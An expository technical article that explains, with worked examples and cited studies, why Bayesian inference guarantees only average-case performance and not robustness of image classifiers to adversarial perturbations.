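# Why standard Bayesian inference does not guarantee robustness to adversarial inputs

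## Bayesian classification and adversarial perturbations

Bayesian inference learns from data by keeping a probability distribution over a model's possible settings, whereas most training methods keep only the best setting they find. In classification, a model assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. A Bayesian model does this by averaging predictions over its possible settings, weighting each by how plausible it was beforehand and how well it explains the training data. An adversarial perturbation is a small change that someone makes to an input so that a classifier errs. Battista Biggio's group, working in computer security, and Christian Szegedy's, working on deep image classifiers, described such changes independently in 2013, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) recount in *Lipschitz Thinking*. Bayesian averaging does not guarantee robustness to these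 perturbations, because the standard calculation scores each setting on the training inputs exactly as observed and does not limit how much the prediction can change a short distance from an input.

### From prior to prediction

A neural network for classification takes an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns one score per class. The scores depend on the network's parameters w, the weights that training adjusts. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. For example, scores of 2.2 for "cat" and 0 for "dog" become probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10. The likelihood of a labelled example is the softmax probability of its correct label. The likelihood of a whole training set D is the product of these probabilities, on the usual assumption that the labels are independent once the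 inputs and weights are fixed. *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2021) calls this the standard likelihood.

The prior, p(w), is the probability distribution over parameters before the data arrive. Bayes' rule combines it with the likelihood to give the posterior, the distribution over parameters once the data are in:

p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) · p(w)

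The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so we still have to divide the products on the right by their total to make them sum to one. With the standard likelihood, this gives the standard posterior.

Suppose that a model has only three possible parameter settings, A, B and C, and that the task is to tell cats from dogs.

| Setting | Prior | Likelihood of the training labels | Prior × likelihood | Posterior | Probability of "cat" for a new image |
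|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

A and B fit the training labels equally well, so A has twice B's posterior weight only because it had twice B's prior weight. To classify the new image, the model averages the class probabilities over the posterior, which gives the posterior predictive. The probability of "cat" is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, so the model labels the image a cat.

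A real network has a continuum of settings, and the sum becomes an integral. Practitioners estimate it by drawing S settings w₁, …, w_S from the posterior and averaging their predictions:

p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/S) · Σₛ p(y | x, wₛ)

Every draw counts equally in this average because settings with more posterior weight are already drawn more often. Ten draws from the toy posterior might give A five times, B four times and C once, for an estimate of 0.71 instead of the exact 0.74. More draws bring the estimate closer.

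A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed setting. A Gaussian process (GP) puts the prior directly on functions, and the function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. A formula called the kernel sets how strongly the values at two inputs vary together, and most kernels make the values at nearby inputs strongly correlated. When the task is to predict a number and the noise is Gaussian, linear algebra gives the posterior exactly. In classification, the function values pass through a softmax or a similar function, so the exact formula no longer holds and the posterior must be approximated.

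For neural networks, the obstacle is computing the total to divide by. The products in the table add up easily to 0.10, but a network's total is an integral over all the weights at once. No formula solves this integral because the outputs depend on the weights in a non-linear way. Trying every setting of the weights is also infeasible, since a network of only 100 weights, tried at ten values each, has 10¹⁰⁰ of them.

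Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) avoids the division because it needs only the undivided product of prior and likelihood and the gradient of its logarithm. The method treats the current weights as the position of a particle on a landscape that is lower where posterior probability is higher. It gives the particle a random push, follows its motion for many small steps, then accepts or rejects the final position by a rule that corrects for errors in the step-by-step simulation. If the process runs long enough, the accepted positions are samples from the exact posterior, but this takes a great deal of computation. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, used 512 specialised processors and reported that one sample can take tens of thousands of passes through the training data. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in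 ten classes, their separate runs agreed closely on about 91% of the predicted probabilities but were clearly sampling from different distributions for some individual weights, which leaves some doubt about the result. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, put the practical limit of HMC at a few hundred thousand parameters.

Variational inference (VI) trades exactness for speed. It starts from a simple family of distributions, often an independent Gaussian for each weight, and adjusts the means and variances to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the posterior, a measure of how much the two distributions differ. This divergence can't be computed directly because the posterior is unknown, so VI maximises an equivalent objective that can be computed, the average log-likelihood under the simple distribution minus that distribution's divergence from the prior. The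 method scales to large networks, but if the family does not contain the true posterior, some error remains however long the computation runs. A network's posterior usually has many separate peaks, while the Gaussian has only one. Experiments on BNNs therefore always test some approximation to the posterior, and their failures or successes may be due to that approximation rather than to Bayesian inference itself.

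### What the adversary may do

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that a claim of robustness needs a threat model, which states the adversary's goals, capabilities and knowledge, because without one no experiment could contradict the claim. The attacks considered here are evasion attacks, which the taxonomy of the US standards institute, NIST (2025), defines as altering the inputs to a finished model at deployment, whereas poisoning attacks interfere with training. In an evasion attack, the training data are clean and the posterior is already fixed, and the adversary changes only the new input. The adversary may aim to make the model predict any wrong class or one particular wrong class.

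The adversary is usually assumed to have "white-box" knowledge, which covers the whole system, including its parameters. Carlini and colleagues defend this assumption with a principle from cryptography, that nobody should rely on keeping a method secret. For a BNN, the adversary therefore knows the posterior, or the exact samples being averaged. A defender may draw fresh samples for each prediction and keep them secret, but the adversary is still assumed to know the distribution they come from.

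The adversary's capability is a radius ε, the maximum allowed distance between the original input and the altered one. Most papers use one of two distances. The l∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel, and the l2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Radii under the two distances can't be compared directly. On a handwritten digit of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1, a change of 0.1 to every pixel has an l∞ size of 0.1 and an l2 size of 2.8. An l2 radius of 0.5 would let the adversary change one pixel by 0.5, or all 784 by about 0.018.

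A small radius is meant to keep the true class from changing within it, so that a changed prediction is an error. Carlini and colleagues concede that this kind of threat model is very limited and matches real attackers poorly. They defend it as well defined and as a minimum test, since a model that fails it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

Within the radius the adversary looks for the perturbation δ that does the most damage:

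maximise −log p(y | x + δ, D) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

y is the true class, ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation under the chosen distance, and the loss to be maximised grows as the probability of the true class falls. The probability inside the logarithm is the average, because a Bayesian classifier uses the average to choose a label. In the cat example, suppose that a small shift of the image lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 under the three settings. The posterior weights stay fixed after training, so the average drops from 0.74 to 0.46 and the label becomes "dog", which makes the shifted image an adversarial example.

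Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the model correctly classifies every point within the perturbation radius. At radius zero, it equals ordinary accuracy.

Ordinary accuracy is easy to estimate by testing a random sample of inputs, but such testing is very unlikely to find the rare worst-case failures that an adversary searches for deliberately. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing that failure.

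### Attacks as approximate solvers

The maximisation has no general solution for a neural network, whose loss can have many separate peaks within the radius. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, treats the loss as if it were a straight-line function of the input. The gradient g then gives the rate at which the loss rises with each pixel, and a perturbation δ raises the loss by the sum of gᵢδᵢ. If no pixel may move by more than ε, the best choice is to move every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction its gradient points:

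x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

The gain is ε times the sum of the absolute gradients, so many tiny contributions in the same direction add up to a large one.

For logistic regression, a model with a single linear score, the FGSM step is the exact worst case. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to separate handwritten threes from sevens. Its error rate was 1.6% on the unaltered digits and 99% on digits perturbed at an l∞ radius of 0.25. The digits are nearly pure black and white, so people can still read them easily after a change of this size. On all ten digits, a more flexible neural network misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Training the network on digits with 0.25 randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel helped little, and the error rate under FGSM was still 86.2%. The effects of random changes mostly cancel out, so this training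 included few examples of the kind of change that causes errors.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the gradient step, moving the input a short way each time and recomputing the gradient at the new point. If a step takes the input outside the permitted region, the method projects it back to the nearest permitted point. For the l∞ distance, this means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. Running PGD from several random starting points lowers the risk of stopping at a minor peak. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, but acknowledged that there might be an isolated peak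 with a far higher loss that no run had found.

Both methods apply to a BNN with one adjustment. Feng and colleagues take the gradient of the loss of the averaged prediction, so that the attack targets the classifier in use rather than one sampled network.

### Why a failed attack proves nothing

An attack returns one perturbed input, whose loss is at most the true maximum within the allowed radius. An error on that input shows that the classifier is not robust at the original input, but a correct answer does not show that it is robust, because a better search might still find an error elsewhere within the radius. Robust accuracy measured by attack is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

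The overestimate can be large. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, retested several published defences with stronger attacks. One defence had kept 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when pixels could move by up to 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, but its accuracy fell below 10% under the new attack. Another had kept 75% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, when pixels could move by up to 2 steps, and it fell to zero. A common cause of such overestimates is gradient masking, in which the defended model's gradients are close to zero or uninformative. FGSM and PGD then have no usable direction to follow, so they miss errors that still exist. One attack in the retest didn't use exact gradients and instead estimated a direction from how the loss changed under small random displacements. Carlini and colleagues therefore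 ask researchers to design attacks against the particular defence they are testing. If a serious attempt of that kind fails, that is some evidence of robustness, but not proof.

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a given radius changes a stated property of the prediction, usually the predicted class, so it covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet. The simplest kind uses a Lipschitz constant L, which bounds how much the scores can change per unit change in the input. Brau and colleagues show that if the highest score exceeds the second highest by a margin m, no perturbation of l2 size up to m / (√2 · L) can change the class. For example, a margin of 2.2 with L = 2 certifies a radius of about 0.78.

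Certification can underestimate robustness, whereas attacks can overestimate it. Deciding exactly whether a perturbation can change the predicted class is NP-complete for common networks, and all known exact methods can become impractically slow as the network grows, so practical verifiers solve an easier problem with looser bounds. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) points out that a loose verifier can fail to certify a robust input. Certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that are both correctly classified and certified, is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy. If 60 of 100 test images are still classified correctly under an attack and a verifier certifies 35 of them, the robust accuracy on the 100 images is between 35% and 60%, and the other 25 that survived the attack remain undecided. A certificate shows only that the predicted class is stable, so a classifier that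 confidently mistakes a dog for a cat may have a valid certificate for "cat".

Bayesian models seemed promising in this setting because they represent epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from not knowing the parameters. Settings A and B fit the training labels equally well but give the new image probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and this disagreement reflects epistemic uncertainty. A single trained network has no equivalent. If perturbed inputs fall where the training data left the parameters undetermined, the disagreement should grow and reveal the attack. Wicker and colleagues mention the intuition that this could serve as "a natural protection", and Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, write of "early hopes" that Bayesian methods might be inherently robust.

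## What Bayesian inference guarantees about predictions

Whether these hopes were reasonable depends on what Bayesian theory proves about predictions. Its main results concern averages over inputs, while an adversary looks for the worst point near each input. If ℓ(x) is the classifier's loss at x and E is the average over natural inputs, the two quantities are:

average loss = E[ ℓ(x) ]

adversarial loss = E[ max ℓ(x + δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

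The adversarial loss is also an average over natural inputs, but it first takes the maximum loss around each one, so it can be much higher than the ordinary average loss. Suppose the brightness of an image's top-left pixel is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a classifier is right except when this brightness falls in one of ten narrow bands, centred at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. Each band is 0.0000001 wide, so together they have a probability of one in a million, and the classifier's accuracy is 99.9999%. Yet every brightness is within 0.05 of the centre of a band. An adversary who can change this one pixel by up to 0.05 can cause an error on every image, so robust accuracy at that radius is zero.

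### Optimality and calibration on average

If the prior and the model are right, the posterior predictive has the lowest average log loss of any prediction rule. The proof is short. Suppose that the true parameters w come from the prior and that all labels come from the model with those parameters. Let q(y | x, D) be any rule that turns the training data D and a new input x into class probabilities, and write π(y | x, D) for the posterior predictive. For somebody who knows D and x but not w, the probability of label y is π(y | x, D). The expected log loss of q at this x and D is therefore −Σ π log q, summed over the classes. Subtracting the expected loss of π itself leaves a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if q and π agree and positive otherwise:

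Σ π log(π / q) = KL(π ‖ q)

Averaging over training sets and inputs gives the result:

E[loss of q] − E[loss of π] = E[KL(π ‖ q)] ≥ 0

In the cat example, reporting the posterior predictive of 0.74 gives an expected loss of 0.573. Reporting 0.9, the prediction of the most probable setting, raises the expected loss to 0.677.

*Variational Prediction* (2023) traces this kind of optimality to a 1975 paper by John Aitchison. *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Kobialka, Hülskamp and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best rule is unique only "up to null sets", so two optimal rules can differ on inputs of total probability zero. It also notes that the usual formula assumes the new input carries no information about how labels depend on inputs. If the input does carry such information under the prior, the best rule must also update the posterior on that input.

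The average in this theorem runs over parameters, training sets, inputs and labels, so a mistake at one input counts only in proportion to that input's probability. Suppose there are two classes and the posterior predictive gives the right class probability 0.999 everywhere. A second rule copies it except in the ten bands, where it gives the right class probability 0.001. The divergence between the two rules is 6.9 inside the bands, but the bands have a probability of only one in a million. The second rule's average loss is therefore only 0.0000069 higher, even though an adversary could defeat it on every image. The theorem also doesn't limit the loss of the posterior predictive itself at any particular point.

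The small difference matters in practice because the posteriors that people compute for neural networks are approximations, so their predictions are near-optimal at best. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka et al., 2026) examines networks trained on many simulated datasets to output the posterior predictive directly. Training minimises the average loss over those datasets. The networks came very close to a reference computed by long sampling runs, but the remaining gap depended on which dataset sizes were common in training. It appeared on small datasets when the training sizes were spread evenly, and on large datasets when small sizes were more common.

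The theorem also assumes that the model is correct. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (2025) points out that optimality fails when the true distribution lies outside the model, and that more data will not generally correct the predictive uncertainty. Hülskamp's group similarly note that if tasks in deployment come from a different distribution than the training prior, the best predictor is the one for the deployment distribution rather than the one for the prior.

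Calibration follows from the same assumptions. A classifier is calibrated if the inputs to which it gives an 80% chance of "cat" are cats 80% of the time. For each training set and input where the posterior predictive probability of "cat" is 80%, the label is "cat" with probability 80%, so the proportion across all such cases is also 80%. *Bayesian Classification and Regression with High Dimensional Features* (2007) proves this and notes that the average is over both the data and parameters drawn from the prior. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) states that calibration is a concern in formal Bayesian inference only if the prior or model might be wrong or the computation might fail.

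Because this guarantee averages over parameters, it can hold even when the predictions are wrong for every individual parameter value. Suppose half the coins in a bag land heads 90% of the time and the other half 50%. Before any tosses, the Bayesian probability of heads for a coin from the bag is 0.7, which is the average for the bag but not the heads rate of any coin in it. Averaging over inputs also hides errors. In the two-class example, the ten bands lower the share of correct labels among predictions of 0.999 only from 99.9% to 99.8999%.

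An adversary also changes which inputs fall into each group. Among natural images to which a calibrated classifier gives a 46% chance of "cat", 46% are cats. If an adversary takes photographs of cats and alters each one until the classifier's probability of "cat" falls to 46%, all the altered images are still cats. The adversary used the true label to choose the alterations, which violates the assumption behind the proof.

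### Consistency and generalisation bounds

A posterior predictive is consistent if it approaches the true class probabilities as the training set grows. A theorem to this effect must specify a distance between the two. Kobialka's group use total variation, which for class probabilities is half the sum of the absolute differences, so it runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for completely contradictory ones. If the posterior concentrates on the true distribution, they show that

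∫ TV(prediction at x, truth at x) · p(x) dx → 0

where p(x) is the density of natural inputs. They accordingly describe the convergence as holding for "typical queries".

Results for particular models use the same kind of average. *Posterior consistency of Gaussian process prior for nonparametric binary regression* weights the distance by the input distribution, on the grounds that consistency is directly related to where the inputs fall. *Bayesian inference with rescaled Gaussian process priors* (2007) gives convergence rates for Gaussian process classification in squared error integrated over the input distribution. *Posterior Contraction for Sparse Neural Networks in Besov Spaces with Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2025) also averages the squared error over the inputs in its analysis of Bayesian neural networks.

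If the average distance has fallen to 0.001, at most 0.2% of natural inputs can have predictions that are off by more than 0.5, since a larger share would push the average above 0.001. The theorem does not restrict where those inputs lie, so every other natural input could have one of them nearby. It also does not constrain predictions where natural inputs never fall, because p(x) is zero there.

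Smoothness helps when inputs have few dimensions. The 2007 GP result takes inputs from a single interval. If errors change gradually over that interval, any serious error covers a noticeable part of it and raises the average. When inputs are evenly spread, an error that covers a tenth of the interval has a probability of 0.1. For an image of 784 pixels, an error that covers a tenth of the range of every pixel would have a probability of 10⁻⁷⁸⁴. Real images are far from evenly spread, but the calculation illustrates how the average error can stay small in high dimensions despite a serious error in one region.

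PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") do not require the prior or the model to be right. They concern any distribution Q over parameters, which may depend on the training data, as long as the prior does not. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) states the classical form for n independent training examples:

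expected error ≤ training error + √[ (KL(Q ‖ prior) + ln(2√n / η)) / 2n ]

Both errors are averages over networks drawn from Q, and the inequality holds for all Q at once with probability at least 1 − η over the draw of the training set. With 50,000 examples, a divergence of 5,000 and η = 0.05, the expected error is at most 22 percentage points above the training error. Holding for all Q is a strong guarantee about parameters, but the expected error is still an average over natural inputs, and the ten bands would add one millionth to it. Researchers have derived versions for adversarial loss, which measures the error under the worst-case perturbation of each input.

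### Small error sets in high dimensions

The banded classifier is contrived, and a sensible prior would give it almost no weight. But in high dimensions, a small set of errors can lie close to most inputs even when the classifier is not contrived. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues showed this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), using two spheres in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. They trained a neural network on 50 million points to decide which sphere a point came from. It made no errors on 20 million random test points. They then ran a PGD search restricted to the inner sphere, so that the true class could not change. The search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

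Gilmer's group also proved a limit that applies to any classifier on this task. If a share μ of the inner sphere is misclassified, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. An error rate of one in a million corresponds to 4.75 standard deviations, so in 500 dimensions the average distance is at most about 0.21. In 50,000 dimensions it is about 0.02. This holds even when all the errors are packed into a single cap, the arrangement that keeps them as far as possible from everything else. The limit applies to a posterior predictive as much as to a single network, unless its error rate is exactly zero.

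Zero error is possible on this task, and a simpler network, whose errors can be calculated from its coefficients, reached it after training on 50 million points. After training on only a million points, the network made no errors on random tests, but adversarial examples remained. In another experiment, this network started at an error-free setting and was trained further on the average log loss. Its average loss on test points fell, but its worst-case loss rose rapidly, and adversarial examples appeared after 1,000 steps. The posterior predictive minimises average log loss under its assumptions, so this experiment is direct evidence that improving that quantity can make the worst case worse. However, the experiment involved a single trained network and no posterior.

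Photographs do not lie on spheres, and Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) caution in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* that it is unclear whether image distributions are concentrated. They call a distribution concentrated if any set with, say, 1% of the probability is a small distance from 99% of the points.

Noisy copies of a photograph are easier to analyse because Gaussian noise is known to be concentrated. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image moves it an l2 distance of about 5.5. If a classifier errs on 1% of the noisy copies, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that at least half of the copies are within 0.23 of an error. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) compared trained image classifiers with this theory. In one example, the error rate in noise and an assumed flat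 decision boundary predicted an error at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. Real classifiers can therefore have errors very close to an image even if they misclassify only a modest share of its noisy copies.

### Four meanings of "robust"

Statisticians use "robust Bayesian inference" for several kinds of protection, most of which do not concern altered test inputs. One is resistance to outliers in the training data. The standard posterior compares two parameter settings by the logarithm of the ratio of their likelihoods, which has no upper limit. If one setting gives an observed label a probability of 0.5 and the other gives it 0.000001, that label alone contributes 13.1 to the comparison, and a less probable label could contribute more. The rho-posterior replaces the logarithm with a bounded function, which never exceeds 4 when scaled to match the logarithm for settings that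 nearly agree. The original version was impractical because it compares every setting with its strongest competitor. *Robust Bayesian Inference via Variational Approximations of Generalized Rho-Posteriors* (Khribch and Alquier, 2026) uses a soft average over competitors instead, and its guarantees carry over to variational inference. *Amortised and provably-robust simulation-based inference* (Bharti, Dellaporta and colleagues, 2026) replaces the likelihood with a loss that gives extreme observations less weight, which also provides resistance to outliers.

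Robustness can also mean insensitivity to the choice of prior or model. In Bayesian distributionally robust optimisation, a decision-maker picks the action with the lowest expected loss under the worst distribution close to the assumed one. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026) separate the effect of errors in the posterior from that of errors in the likelihood in *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*. Sensitivity to the posterior disappears as more data determine the parameters, but sensitivity to the likelihood generally remains. The worst case in this method is over probability distributions for parameters and outcomes, whereas an adversary who perturbs a test image searches over inputs.

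"Robust" can also mean resistant to poisoning of the training data. *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas, 2026) shows that standard posteriors can lack this resistance. The attacker uses samples from the posterior to choose a few observations to delete or duplicate. In the paper's experiments, deleting a handful of observations could reverse the recommended decision from a Bayesian analysis.

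A posterior can resist outliers without resisting perturbed test inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues used logistic regression to separate handwritten threes from sevens, and FGSM made the classifier err on 99% of digits. If we keep its pixel weights fixed, treat only the threshold on its score as unknown, and compute a rho-posterior for that threshold, a mislabelled training digit has a bounded effect. Khribch and Alquier note that the related rho-estimator approaches the ordinary maximum-likelihood estimate when the model is right and data are plentiful, so with thousands of correctly labelled digits the threshold should end up close to its original value. The classifier would then be almost unchanged, and the attack would shift its score by the same amount regardless of the threshold.

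## Why exact inference with a correct model can still be fooled

The guarantees for Bayesian predictions hold on average over natural inputs, so a classifier can satisfy them and still make errors that an adversary can find. This can happen even with an exact posterior, a correct model and unlimited data. Such a classifier can be right on 99.99% of natural inputs but on only 4.4% of them after a small shift.

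### What the likelihood leaves open

The standard likelihood scores a parameter setting only on its predictions at the training inputs. If two settings w and w′ make the same predictions there, their likelihoods are equal, and Bayes' rule leaves their odds where the prior put them:

p(w | D) / p(w′ | D) = p(w) / p(w′)

Two parameter settings, w and w′, can agree on a training image and still behave very differently a short distance away. Suppose a classifier distinguishes cats from dogs, and both settings give a training photograph of a cat a 0.95 probability of "cat". Under w this probability hardly changes when the image shifts slightly, but under w′ it drops to 0.05 after a shift of 0.1 in one direction. If these are the only two settings and the prior favours w′ by three to one, the posterior predictive probability of "cat" at the shifted image is 0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.275, so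 the classifier labels the image "dog". Adding more correctly labelled copies of the original photograph would not change this, because both settings give those copies the same likelihood.

Only the prior and the model class can count against w′. The prior can give it little weight, and the model class, the set of functions the model can represent, can exclude it. In *The Effect of Prior Lipschitz Continuity on the Adversarial Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Blaas and Roberts (2021) similarly argue that once the training data are fixed, the robustness of a Bayesian neural network depends only on its architecture and prior.

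A training example close to the shifted image would distinguish w from w′, but such examples are extremely rare in high dimensions. If inputs have 1,001 independent Gaussian features with a standard deviation of 1, the chance that a second input from the same class lies within 0.2 of the first on every feature is about 10⁻⁹⁵⁰. A model's prediction for a shifted input therefore depends on its assumptions about how the labels of distant inputs are related.

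The argument so far shows only that Bayesian inference permits unstable settings, and a sensible prior might give them almost no weight. But in the next example, the data favour the vulnerable setting.

### A correct model that fails

Suppose that two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, are equally likely, and that each input has 1,001 features. Given the class, the features are independent Gaussians with variance 1. One strong feature, x₀, has mean 2y, and the other 1,000 are weak, each with mean 0.1y. A single weak feature identifies the class only 54% of the time, but all 1,000 together do so 99.9% of the time. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) introduced this kind of problem, in a version whose strong feature takes only two values.

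Let the model be correct, and let the posterior have concentrated on the true parameters, as it would with unlimited data. The posterior predictive is then the true probability of each class given the input. If a feature has mean my and variance 1, the logarithm of the ratio between its two class densities at x is

−(x − m)²/2 + (x + m)²/2 = 2mx

The features are independent, so these terms add up to the log-odds of class +1:

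z(x) = 4x₀ + 0.2(x₁ + … + x₁₀₀₀)

The probability of class +1 is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). This is a logistic regression in which the strong feature has weight 4 and each weak feature has weight 0.2.

For inputs from class +1, the mean of z is 4 × 2 + 0.2 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 28. Its variance is 4² + 1,000 × 0.2² = 56, so its standard deviation is 7.48. The classifier is right when z is positive, which happens with probability Φ(28 / 7.48) = Φ(3.74), or about 99.99%, where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x standard deviations above the mean. By symmetry, the accuracy is the same for class −1.

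Now let an adversary shift every feature by up to 0.2. All the weights are positive, so the worst shift for class +1 lowers every feature by the full 0.2 and reduces z by

0.2 × (4 + 1,000 × 0.2) = 40.8

The strong feature accounts for only 0.8 of this drop, and the weak features account for the other 40. The mean of z falls from 28 to −12.8 while its standard deviation stays the same, so accuracy falls to Φ(−12.8 / 7.48) = Φ(−1.71), or about 4.4%.

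A classifier that uses only the sign of the strong feature is slightly less accurate on natural inputs, at Φ(2) = 97.7%. The same attack lowers the strong feature's mean from 2 to 1.8 and this classifier's accuracy to Φ(1.8) = 96.4%.

The posterior predictive is also confident in its errors. At log-odds of −12.8, it gives the true class a probability of about one in 360,000. On about 86% of attacked inputs, it assigns more than 99% probability to the wrong class. The posterior contains only one setting, so epistemic uncertainty is zero and disagreement between settings cannot reveal the attack.

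Training makes the robust alternative extremely improbable. One robust setting gives the strong feature a weight of 4 and the weak features a weight of 0. Its average log loss on natural inputs is about 0.060, compared with about 0.0003 for the true setting. After 1,000 training examples, the expected gap in log-likelihood is about 60. If the two settings had equal prior probability, the odds against the robust one would be around 10²⁶ to one.

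For any logistic model, a short calculation limits how far the posterior predictive can move. The curve 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) never has a slope above one quarter. A perturbation δ of l∞ size at most ε changes z by at most ε times the l1 norm of the weights, written ‖w‖₁, which is the sum of their absolute values. Averaging over the posterior gives

|p(y | x + δ, D) − p(y | x, D)| ≤ (ε / 4) · E‖w‖₁

In the example, ‖w‖₁ = 4 + 200 = 204, so at a radius of 0.2 the bound on the change in probability is 10.2. A probability can't change by more than 1, so this bound is vacuous. It guarantees a change below 0.5 only for a radius under 0.0098.

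Blaas and Roberts derive a similar bound for deep networks. They multiply the average norm of each layer's weight matrix and a factor for the activation function's steepest slope. Their derivation replaces the average of a product with a product of averages, which is valid when the weights of different layers are independent. The weights are independent under the priors and approximate posteriors in their study, but generally not under an exact posterior.

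### Whether the prediction for the shifted input is wrong

A defender of Bayesian inference might reply that the posterior predictive is right about the shifted input. Of naturally occurring inputs with log-odds of −12.8, all but about one in 360,000 would belong to class −1. On this view, the attack has moved the input into the other class, and the classifier classifies it correctly.

A Bayes classifier picks the most probable class at every input under the true distribution. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) proves that such a classifier has no adversarial examples if natural data cover the whole input domain, because it then agrees with the ground truth everywhere. Adversarial examples can exist where natural data do not cover the domain. Gaussian features cover the whole domain, so the worked example has no adversarial examples under this result's definition, even though an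 attack reduces its accuracy to 4.4%.

The disagreement is about which label is correct. The formal result uses the most probable label of a natural input at the shifted point, while the usual threat model keeps the original object's label. The defender would be right if the change actually turned the object into a member of the other class.

When the label stays with the object, the posterior predictive answers the wrong question. It conditions on the event that nature produced this input, whereas the event that occurred is that an attacker produced it from another input. The difference can reverse the conclusion. Suppose we know that an attacker shifts every feature by 0.2 against the true class. The strong feature then has mean 1.8y and each weak feature has mean −0.1y, so the correct log-odds are

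z*(x) = 3.6x₀ − 0.2(x₁ + … + x₁₀₀₀)

An attacked input from class +1 has mean log-odds of 3.6 × 1.8 + 0.2 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 26.5 under this formula, compared with −12.8 under the standard formula. The weak features are now evidence for the correct class because the attacker has reversed them.

The new formula is just as fragile if its assumption is false. If a defender wrongly expects this attack, the formula gives an unaltered input from class +1 mean log-odds of 3.6 × 2 − 20 = −12.8, which favors the wrong class. To condition on the right event, the defender needs an explicit model of what the attacker may do.

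### Smoother priors

Another objection is that the prior was too permissive, since a prior that favours functions with small slopes should produce a posterior whose predictions change slowly. Blaas and Roberts tested this with zero-mean Gaussian priors, for which a smaller variance makes large weights less likely. They proved that, under variational inference with an independent Gaussian for each weight, a smaller prior variance lowers their bound on the slope of the posterior predictive.

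Their experiments used a small network with three hidden layers and 5,000 training images each from MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). They attacked 1,000 test images with several versions of PGD at an l∞ radius of 0.1. The table gives averages over five training runs. Accuracies are percentages, and "loss" is the average log loss on the attacked images.

| Prior variance | MNIST, clean | MNIST, attacked | MNIST, loss | Fashion-MNIST, clean | Fashion-MNIST, attacked | Fashion-MNIST, loss |
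|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 2.3 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 2.3 |
| 0.1 | 94.5 | 23.6 | 3.6 | 83.4 | 6.2 | 6.9 |
| 1 | 94.8 | 30.9 | 6.6 | 82.7 | 8.3 | 19.0 |
| 10 | 93.3 | 20.5 | 18.5 | 80.5 | 8.8 | 17.5 |

Reducing the variance from 10 to 0.1 lowered the estimated l2 Lipschitz constant of the averaged scores from about 32 to below 4 on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The loss under attack also fell, but accuracy under attack did not improve consistently. On MNIST, this accuracy was highest at a variance of 1, and on Fashion-MNIST it fell slightly as the variance dropped from 10 to 0.1. At a variance of 0.01, the networks gave practically the same output for every image, so their predictions were perfectly stable but no more accurate than guessing.

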